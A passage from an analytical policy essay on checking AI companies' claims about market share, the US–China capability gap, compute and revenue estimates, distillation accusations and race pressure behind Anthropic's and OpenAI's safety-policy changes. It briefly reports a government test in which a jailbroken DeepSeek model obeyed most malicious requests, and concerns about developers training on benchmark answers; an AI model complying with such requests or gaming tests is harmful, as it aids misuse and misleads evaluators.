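A large market share doesn't prove monopoly power if newcomers can take it away, and there was some evidence that they could. Grok and DeepSeek had recently entered, investors were investing heavily, and no company's models stayed far ahead on technical tests for long. But a new model that performs well doesn't necessarily attract ChatGPT's users, and the court had no experiment like List's to test whether it would.

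The evidence that people were leaving search engines for chatbots was also thin. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he thought chatbots might be the reason. But Apple stood to gain if the judge believed that AI was already weakening Google. Google had paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022, and the judge could ban such payments. Google found in its own tracking that its chatbot, Gemini, wasn't taking a significant number of queries from its search engine. Google's US searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it began showing AI-written summaries above the results.

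The threat from chatbots to Google was mostly a forecast. Witnesses expected chatbots to improve at the shopping queries that earn search engines much of their money, and Mehta accepted that they probably would. He acknowledged that predicting the future is not a judge's strength.

He ordered Google to stop making exclusive deals and to share some of its data with competitors, but he let it keep paying to be the default. He thought a payment ban could badly hurt phone makers and small browser companies, and that well-funded AI companies were in a better position to challenge Google than any traditional search company except perhaps Microsoft. He is "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if competition doesn't substantially recover. This is a sensible way to act on a forecast that might be wrong, though he set no figure for how much recovery would be enough.

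Lima-Strong (2025) observes in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* that the judge's account of the AI market echoed many points from Google's defense. Lima-Strong's outlet, Tech Policy Press, discloses a donation from DuckDuckGo, a Google competitor. The judge's account may still be right, but Google's claim about AI was tested much less than Meta's claim about TikTok.

A final judgment followed on December 5, 2025. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) explains that the judgment lasts six years, covers Gemini as well as search, and limits any deal that makes Google the default to one year. Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants it to throw out the finding of monopoly.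 Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

Google's share of search hardly moved in the meantime. The web traffic firm StatCounter put it at about 90% worldwide throughout 2025. But StatCounter calculates these shares from the visits that search engines send to websites, so someone who asks ChatGPT instead of searching drops out of the count without lowering Google's share. The steady 90% therefore shows that Google isn't losing to other search engines. To find out whether it is losing to chatbots, one would have to track the same people's use of Google and chatbots.

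### Measuring switching between AI models

AI developers sell several products, and each may face very different competition. A student choosing a free assistant has different alternatives from a programmer choosing a coding tool or a bank building a model into its own software. An official should therefore ask which customers a developer means when it talks about competition.

Outages offer one test of how readily users switch between developers. On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT had problems for much of the day. A regulator could ask other developers for their hourly usage that day and on the same weekday in earlier weeks. Percentage changes could mislead her, though. According to Google's figures from that March, ChatGPT received about 50 million queries an hour and Gemini about 6 million. If just 5% of ChatGPT's queries had moved to Gemini, Gemini's traffic would have jumped by over 40%. That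 jump could be mistaken for a sign of fierce competition, even though the other 95% of the queries had gone elsewhere or nowhere. She should also allow for people who simply waited, since questions can often be put off for a few hours.

On the same day, OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% for companies that build it into their own software. Price cuts can also show whether customers switch between developers. If OpenAI's new business came from rivals, their sales should have fallen or grown more slowly, but if customers were just using more AI, rivals' sales should have changed little. Comparing usage in the week before June 10 with the week after would mix the effects of the price cut and the outage, so the analysis needs hourly data for the outage and several weeks of data for the price cut.

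When a developer cuts off a customer, what users do next can help show whether they see rival models as close substitutes. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to Claude that it had given Windsurf, a maker of coding software, with less than a week's notice. There were reports at the time that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Windsurf responded by offering Gemini at a discount and letting users connect their own Claude accounts. It would help to know how many users accepted Gemini, how many took the trouble to connect Claude themselves, and how many left for another coding tool that still offered Claude. If most did either of the last two, those programmers didn't see Gemini as a close substitute. The discount suggests that Windsurf expected some resistance, but it is weak evidence because any company might offer one to calm its customers.

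In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. Those companies' later choices could show which models replace Claude in China, but they would be weaker evidence about American customers, for the same reason that Boasberg was cautious about India.

These events could show customers switching between products, but developers hold most of the data, and the public figures mainly describe how much people use each product. Those figures also depend on the unit of measurement. Many people use more than one assistant, so the market looks more evenly divided when measured by users than by queries. Boasberg preferred time spent as the measure for social media because advertising revenue depends on it. For AI models that customers pay for, spending is probably the best measure. Counting the text that models process would give too much weight to coding programs, which can run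 for hours on one request.

### Surveys by investors

Some of the most widely quoted figures on business customers come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and large investor in Anthropic. In July 2025 it estimated that Anthropic had 32% of business use of language models, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%. Menlo gains if other investors and customers believe Anthropic leads.

Menlo's figures could still be right. OpenAI's estimate that Claude had 3% of the chatbot market doesn't contradict them, because it covered a different product. But the survey was small. Menlo questioned 150 technical leaders, and in a random sample of that size a gap of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. The sample may also not have been random, since a venture firm can most easily reach the startups it funds and the people they do business with. Before using such a figure, an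 official should find out how the firm chose its respondents, whether any of them had ties to it, and whether "share" meant money, usage or number of customers. Payment records from a company with no stake in any developer would be a better source.

In the same survey, only 11% of respondents had changed their provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the provider they already used. This could mean that customers are locked in, but they may also have stayed because their provider kept improving its models for fear of losing them. The survey didn't include a question about what they would have done if the price had gone up by 5%.

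A regulator could measure that directly by repeating List's experiment with AI assistants, and wouldn't need any developer's permission. Paying 3,000 people an average of $20 a week for four weeks would cost $240,000, plus the cost of recruiting them and tracking their use on phones and computers. By offering some participants much less than others, the regulator could also see how many people leave when staying becomes only slightly more expensive, which nobody measured in the Meta case.

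## Checking claims about rivals' capabilities and resources

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Photographs eventually showed that the United States was ahead. Several of the people who had claimed the Soviets were ahead had a lot to gain from the claim.

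A CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists what each agency had forecast a year earlier for mid-1961. The Air Force expected 200 Soviet missiles ready to launch, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50. The Air Force stood to get more money if the Soviet force was large, and the Army and Navy competed with it for the same defense budget. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, finds that the worst exaggeration came from the service most likely to benefit. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained from the exaggeration, and in 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing the missiles.

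In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona spy satellite took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. The early Soviet missile needed a huge launch site that was hard to hide, and by September 1961 American intelligence had good coverage of more than half the areas where such sites were likely. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50, partly because it thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a large force. Historians now think there were about four.

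The agencies' interests explain why the Air Force gave the highest figure, but not why every figure was too high. An official who believed the Army and Navy instead of the Air Force would still have expected at least twice as many launchers as the September estimate gave. If she had taken the midpoint of the services' figures, she would have expected 125.

### The checks available for AI

Outsiders need several kinds of evidence because satellite images can show an AI data center but not a model's abilities or a company's training records. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, and Artificial Analysis, a testing company, each combine many benchmarks into an index of how capable models are. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute also test models.

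| Check | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark indices | How well released models do on many tests | Developers may train for the tests, and the best unreleased models are missing |
| Government evaluations | Abilities and security weaknesses, sometimes before release | The government picks the tests and may favor its own country's companies |
| Satellite images, permits and chip sales | The power and chips at a site | Images don't show which chips are inside or who uses them |
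| Audited or leaked accounts | Money earned and spent | Companies define terms differently, and whoever leaks a figure chooses which one |

Tests are also becoming less useful for comparing models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When two models both get nearly everything right on a test, their scores can't show how far apart they are.

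### How many months behind are Chinese developers?

David Edelman of MIT said on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026) that the size of the American lead depends on who you ask: "Three months, six months, 18 months." The estimates differ partly because people convert test scores into months in different ways.

One way to estimate how many months a rival is behind is to divide the gap in scores by how fast the best models improve. Epoch's index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on June 20, 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, scores 150. The frontier therefore rose by 20 points in 13.6 months, or about 1.5 points a month. If the best Chinese model scored 8 points less than the best American one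 (an invented gap), the lag would be 8 divided by 1.5, or a little over five months.

An error of 3 points in the gap would change the estimated lag by two months. The estimate depends just as much on how fast the frontier is improving. If the frontier now rises by 3 points a month, the same 8-point gap is a lag of less than three months. The lag in time can therefore shrink while Chinese models stay as far behind in ability.

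The other method is to find the first American model that did as well as the Chinese one and count the days between their releases. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and reported a score of 79.8% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. A version of OpenAI's o1 released on December 17, 2024, had scored 79.2%, so the lag was at most 34 days. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, and OpenAI had reported 73.3% for o1-preview on September 12, 2024, so the lag was at least 130 days. Someone could therefore argue either that China had caught up or that the United States had a safe lead, depending on which test they cited.

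An average over many tests and models is harder to manipulate in this way. Epoch found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. DeepSeek wrote that its V4 model, released in April 2026, trailed the frontier by about three to six months. CAISI tested the strongest version, V4 Pro, and put the lag at about eight months. Parekh wrote in November that the American lead had grown to nine months, up from between three and six.

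These estimates support Anthropic's claim in May that American systems were "at least several months ahead". They also support the claim that Chinese developers are only months behind, if that claim refers to released models. An 18-month lead looks too long as a general figure, although it could be right for a particular ability.

A company can also be close behind a rival without being likely to overtake it soon. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Chinese AI researchers at a summit in Beijing saw a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake developers such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years. They blamed a shortage of computing power. That is a convenient excuse, but the researchers also had a reason not to give such low odds, because their companies need investors.

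### CAISI's comparisons

CAISI's first big comparison of American and Chinese models, in September 2025, drew the most criticism. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Anthropic repeats both compliance figures in its May paper.

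Critics pointed out that CAISI wasn't a neutral party. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Eric Hartford, who makes open-weight models, argued that CAISI had found no hidden code or spying in DeepSeek's models and had presented the ordinary weaknesses of an open model as a security threat. Outsiders also can't repeat all the tests, because CAISI keeps some private.

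CAISI had a good reason to keep some of its test questions private. If it published every question, developers could train their models on the answers, and a high score would mean little. Private tests may also explain part of the difference between the eight-month lag CAISI found and the shorter one DeepSeek claimed. CAISI also included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, so it didn't compare only open Chinese models with closed American ones.

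Hartford's complaint is a fair criticism of the announcement, but it doesn't undermine the scores. A model that obeys 94% of malicious requests has weak safeguards, which doesn't show whether its capabilities are a month or a year behind. CAISI's estimate of the capability lag is close to the average that Epoch found using different tests and without instructions from the White House. An official can therefore use the estimate without accepting Lutnick's interpretation of it.

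The UK institute has less of a national stake in who leads. Its December 2025 report on AI trends cited outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this roughly agrees with the other estimates. But it isn't an entirely independent check, because it draws on the same sort of public benchmarks.

### Huawei's data center and the computing gap

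China looks much further behind when one counts chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in the country. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch that the Horinger site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceX data center in Tennessee that is the largest in the world.

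They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of the coolers indicate how much power a building can use. They estimated that four buildings could use a total of 286 megawatts. Water vapor above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans suggested that buildings were in use, but one of the four showed neither sign.

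The images couldn't show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred that from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Each 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, so the newer chips equal about 80,000 H100s, and the older ones bring the total to 81,000. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger could have 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

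According to Epoch AI's list of record-holding data centers, a Google site reached the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024. Horinger had about that much in November 2026, so the gap was 27 months, roughly three times the longest recent estimate of the gap between models.

The two measures can differ because training one good model takes only a small part of a frontier developer's computing power. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations, and each H100-equivalent does 400 trillion useful operations a second. Horinger could then finish the training in about 36 days, and Colossus 2 in under three days. Huawei's chips may fall short of that rate when tens of thousands work together. A developer with a site like Colossus 2 can use the rest of the time to try more ideas, recover from failed runs and serve more customers, advantages that benchmark scores reflect late or not at all.

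Chinese developers also use many chips that aren't Huawei's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China legally bought foreign chips equivalent to 460,000 H100s, with 1.5 million Nvidia H20s making up about half of that total. Counting in H100s understates the H20, which is slow at training but arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many, because, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes, those companies don't publish the figure, if they track it at all.

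National totals vary even more with the method. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count, for the research firm SemiAnalysis, is over 24 gigawatts for China and 56 for the United States, so China's capacity is more than 40% of America's. Yet Epoch AI, in line with the forecast that Anthropic cites, expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The two comparisons are compatible because the first measures the electrical capacity of data centers of every kind, while the second measures a year's output of AI chips. A lobbyist could still cite the first as evidence that China is catching up, or the second as evidence that it can't.

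Companies' own announcements about data centers need checking too. In July 2026 a report claimed that the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had finished a one-gigawatt data center that used only Chinese chips, and had switched part of it on (covered in James 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Horinger's working chips draw 170 megawatts. A full gigawatt of similar chips would equal about 476,000 H100s, or roughly 40% of Colossus 2. But when Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions, they found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They may have missed Z.ai's site, or most of it may not have been running. A satellite image of its cooling equipment would help show which.

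Huawei's plans have failed a similar check. In September 2025 the company promised a cluster of more than 520,000 new chips for 2026. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* compared this with a SemiAnalysis forecast that China's main memory maker would supply enough advanced memory that year for at most 300,000 of Huawei's existing chips. Huawei made its announcement just before trade talks between the American and Chinese presidents, and Transformer suspects that China was pretending not to need American chips so that Washington would offer better ones. Nvidia wanted to sell China those chips, so it gained from the same exaggeration, much as the US Air Force had gained from Khrushchev's.

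### When the independent estimates are wrong

Even careful outsiders can all make the same mistake, as the missile forecasters did. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of how much compute Anthropic uses to train Claude models had typically been too high.

Outsiders usually estimate the number of operations used to train a model by multiplying 6 by the number of *parameters* (adjustable values) the model uses at once and by the number of words or word fragments it trains on. Anthropic publishes neither number, so estimators guess them from prices and likely profit margins. Vladimir Nesov, replying in backslashN's thread on LessWrong, had guessed that some of Anthropic's Opus models used 650 billion parameters and trained on 120 fragments per parameter. That gives 78 trillion fragments and about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Kaplan's statement, he lowered his guesses to 450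 billion parameters and 60 fragments per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter as many.

Nesov's new guesses don't confirm Kaplan's statement, because Nesov chose them to fit it. Many other pairs of numbers would fit too, and Nesov also had to change his assumptions about how efficiently Anthropic runs its chips.

Anthropic had reasons to want people to believe that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains leading models cheaply looks attractive to shareholders, and Anthropic had just listed its shares. The claim also supports its proposal to lower the threshold for regulating models from 10²⁶ training operations to 10²⁵. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He also accepted that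 publishing the figure would help competitors. The claim is specific, it concerns Anthropic's own records, and shareholders could sue if it were false. It is probably true, but an outside evaluator with access to the training logs could judge it with much more confidence.

McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms rather than just more computing power. If so, counting chips is a less reliable guide to how close rivals are. In May, when Anthropic was arguing for export controls on chips, it wrote that most gains had historically come from using more computing power. Both claims can be right, because the May claim covers more than a decade, and Anthropic argues that developers need many chips to discover better algorithms. Still, a Chinese developer that learned those algorithms without discovering them itself could match an older American model with far fewer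 chips than the American company used.

Estimating how many chips a developer has is somewhat easier than estimating how it uses them. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that researchers convert this capacity into chips by assuming that what OpenAI adds each year contains the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold that year. The result is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. The estimate still relies on OpenAI's own disclosure, and Epoch AI is less certain about its estimate for Anthropic.

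### One company's revenue, three ways

Financial figures can mislead as badly as estimates from cooling towers, even though they look more solid. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October, Axios reported that it was $20 billion less. At the end of November, it was still about $50 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal.

The two figures differed by $20 billion because they were based on different ways of counting OpenAI's *annualized revenue*, not because OpenAI had lost sales. Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Some customers buy OpenAI's models through a partner, such as a cloud company. In a made-up example, a customer pays the partner $100 and the partner passes $40 to OpenAI, which could count either amount as revenue. Axios's sources said that someone had adjusted the $70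 billion figure upward to count partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter. Four such quarters would make $40 billion. This is lower than the $50 billion figure because the quarter includes earlier months, when the growing company was selling less.

OpenAI's revenue could be reported as $40 billion, $50 billion or $70 billion without any of these figures being false. Comparing OpenAI's $50 billion with a figure for Anthropic that included partners' full sales would overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. A regulator should ask for audited revenue from both companies for the same months, with partners' sales counted in the same way.

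Readers can also use a rival's audited spending to estimate the most computing power it could have rented. A developer that spent $200 million on cloud computing in a year, at $2 an hour for each H100, could have rented about 11,000 of them full-time. If it claims to have used 50,000 full-time, it must own chips, have a cheaper source or be exaggerating. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, now publish accounts that allow this sort of check.

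DeepSeek's claims are harder to check because it isn't publicly listed. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* tests technical claims from a leaked transcript of remarks by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, against technical papers and supply-chain data. This is the right way to use a leak, because although Liang didn't expect the public to hear him, he was talking to investors and had reason to impress them.

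### Accusations of copying

American developers often explain Chinese progress by accusing Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. If the developers are right, Chinese models could be close behind only because American ones are available to copy.

In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had done this, but it didn't publish the evidence. Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic described the kinds of prompts it saw and said it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical data. It didn't publish the records, so outsiders have to trust its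 attribution.

The numbers still allow a rough test of how much the copying could have mattered. When DeepSeek trained several small models to imitate R1 in 2025, it used about 800,000 examples, and the small models improved a great deal. MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times that, Moonshot's is over four times, and DeepSeek's is less than a fifth. If Anthropic's figures are right, copying Claude could have helped MiniMax and Moonshot substantially, but it is unlikely to explain most of DeepSeek's progress, unless DeepSeek also copied other models or used accounts that Anthropic didn't find.

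DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. In a September 2025 Nature paper on R1, it said it hadn't trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The journal's reviewers could question DeepSeek about this but couldn't inspect everything it had trained on. The denial also doesn't cover Claude or later models, so it is compatible with Anthropic's accusation. People also cite the fact that DeepSeek's models sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence because the internet is full of text that ChatGPT wrote, and a model can pick up the name from there.

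Parekh describes a natural experiment that may help. In November 2026 the US government and American developers moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. If Chinese models fall much further behind in 2027, access to all three together probably mattered, as Anthropic claims. But because the restrictions came at the same time, the result won't show how much of the effect came from distillation.

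### Who pays the checkers, and who lets them in

An organization that checks companies' claims can depend on those companies for money, access or both. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch. Epoch revealed only after the announcement that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them. It said that OpenAI had promised not to train on them, and later apologized for not having been more open. Epoch then tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 and published a score of about 10%, even though this was unfavorable to its customer. The two tests used different versions of the model and different sets of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

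Most of Epoch's money comes from donors, mainly Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds Transformer. Epoch didn't need permission to study Horinger, because anyone can buy satellite images. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on permits and company publications.

Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and private testing, including to companies in the industry, so it has a reason to keep developers happy. It can test released models as an ordinary paying customer, and others can repeat many of its tests, which limits how far it could favor any developer. SemiAnalysis sells its data on Chinese data centers to investors, and it published its criticism of everyone else's estimates while launching that product. Its count may still be the best, but readers who don't subscribe can't check it building by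 building.

Taxpayers fund CAISI and the UK institute, but both have relied on voluntary agreements to test American models before release. A developer that disliked their findings could become less cooperative. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how Anthropic divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators more access so they can verify the figures, but like METR's team, they would need the company's permission.

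Many Chinese models are open-weight, which has made them easier to test in one respect. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models private. If that continues, American testers will have to buy access from the Chinese companies, which could refuse to sell it. Estimates of how far Chinese models lag will then become less certain, just as more laws and budgets come to depend on them.

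## Testing whether race pressure drives a developer's decisions

A developer that says "We would slow down if others did" is claiming that pressure from rivals makes it move faster than it otherwise would. Having a close rival doesn't prove this, because the developer might be hurrying for other reasons. Nobody can observe the pace it would choose without that pressure, but the pressure varies over time, so an official can check whether the developer's behavior changes with it.

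Companies have other reasons to hurry. They want revenue sooner, and good researchers like to join whoever is ahead. In his November essay, Amodei also writes that Anthropic can do more to move other companies toward safer practices when it is the leader. A company that believes this would want the lead even if nobody were close behind. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

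| Evidence | If rivals cause the hurry | If rivals are an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates and testing time | Releases come forward, or testing shrinks, after a rival's launch | Testing shrinks whether or not a rival launches anything |
| Safety policies | Promises weaken only where rivals make them costly to keep | Promises weaken everywhere, and the company blames rivals |
| Internal messages | Staff cite rivals to each other when they make decisions | Staff discuss money or control, and cite rivals mainly to outsiders |
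| Former staff | They can name decisions that a rival changed | They describe the same haste when no rival was near |
| Periods of less pressure | The developer slows down | It carries on at the same speed |

### Release dates and testing time

A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, but it had already said in December that it planned to launch the model around the end of January. The larger o3, which OpenAI had expected to release shortly afterward, didn't come out until April. Neither date shows that DeepSeek made OpenAI move faster.

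Google's launch of Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, had a clearer effect. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Delaying advertising meant giving up short-term revenue, so a simple wish for money doesn't explain the order well. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months and that the code red wasn't why it came out that week. She may have been right, although she had a reason to deny that OpenAI had rushed.

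A developer can also hurry by testing less. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that some testers now had days instead of the months they once had. Competition could explain the shorter reviews, but so could better automated tests, which OpenAI was using more. We also can't tell from a long decline in review time which rival, if any, caused it.

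To separate these explanations, an official would need the release dates and testing periods that the developer had planned before each rival's launch. In a hypothetical case, a developer planned 40 days of testing for each of eight models. It tested for an average of 22 days when a rival launched during the planned period, which happened four times, and 37 days for the other four models. Better automation might explain why testing was three days shorter than planned when no rival launched, but probably not the 15-day difference between the two groups. Eight models are still very few, and developers sometimes launch at the same time for a shared reason, such as the arrival of a new generation of chips.

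### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the terms in place by May 2025, if a model needed stronger security than the company had, Anthropic promised to pause training on any model at least as capable until the security was in place. If temporary measures weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the first model from use or delete its weights.

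Anthropic removed the pledge to pause on February 24, 2026. Besides his remark about competitors "blazing ahead", Kaplan told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently made similar arguments, suggesting that no single company could slow down without regulation.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had read an early draft of the new policy, told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign, because it suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with models' capabilities. He also worried that with no clear threshold, the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. The problem Painter described would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors.

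The company's official explanation is closer to Painter's than to Kaplan's. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need were very hard for one company to build. As an example, it cited a RAND report that found protecting model weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

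Rivals make that last problem much worse. If the necessary security doesn't exist yet, keeping the pledge could mean stopping for years, which a company with several competitors might not survive. So Kaplan's reason and the official ones fit together, though someone who heard only Kaplan would overestimate how much of the change was about competitors.

The old policy also already covered the situation Kaplan described. Since October 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. To do so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to act. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if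 rivals didn't match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes when competitors' actions would still lead Anthropic to delay. The appendix covers only "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

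| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until its safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals at that level have strong safeguards | Pause until its safeguards are ready | Delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Some rivals at that level have weak safeguards | Pause, or lower its safeguards and publicly acknowledge the risk | No promise to delay; Anthropic must explain its decision in a public risk report |

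Most of the weakening is in the last row, the situation in which a company under real race pressure would need more freedom. This supports Kaplan's explanation, because a company that only wanted an excuse would have had less reason to promise delays in the other two situations, unless it expected them never to arise.

That is a real possibility, because Anthropic set demanding conditions. To count as ahead, it must have "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and it admits that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is ahead. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still contains an appendix of commitments about competitors. If Anthropic ever delays a model under one of these commitments and is noticeably worse off for it, that will be much better evidence than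 the commitments' wording.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably, mainly because Anthropic now has to publish risk reports that also cover its most dangerous unreleased models. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, dropping the pledge changed Anthropic's stated policy more than its likely behavior. They also point out that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since the admission could trigger a ruinous pause. Anthropic might have wanted to remove that temptation whatever its rivals were doing.

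There are less flattering explanations too. Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors earlier that month, and a promise to stop training is awkward for a company with so much money to spend. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* connects the change to threats from the Defense Department, which was then disputing Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. The timing is suggestive, but the dispute was about a different set of rules, and Anthropic had started work on the new policy long before. Investors' expectations are harder to rule out, because they would have pushed Anthropic in the same direction as its rivals did.

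Williams and Freund suggest another way to test Anthropic's sincerity. If the company can't be careful alone because others won't be, it should be pushing hard for laws that bind everyone, and they thought its efforts in early 2026 fell short of what that argument required. The framework it published that June fit the argument better, while the weaker draft bill that leaked in October fit it worse.

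### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had made its safeguards depend on its rivals ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the statement drew criticism and quoted a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

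The clause is easier to test than Anthropic's policy in one respect, because it depends on a rival's release, which outsiders can see, while Anthropic changed its policy over a situation it expected but hadn't yet faced. If OpenAI ever invokes the clause, anyone can ask which release it was responding to and whether that system lacked safeguards. Without such a release, OpenAI can't honestly cite the clause to justify weakening its own safeguards.

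But OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has an interest in finding that they aren't. Another developer with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's weaker safeguards as a reason to weaken its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this a little, since keeping it would prevent OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards. Anthropic's old footnote included no such limit.

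But OpenAI has also promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that OpenAI never defined which projects would count or how to measure how close they were. So if OpenAI keeps racing after a careful rival pulls ahead, the charter won't be enough to show whether it has broken its promise.

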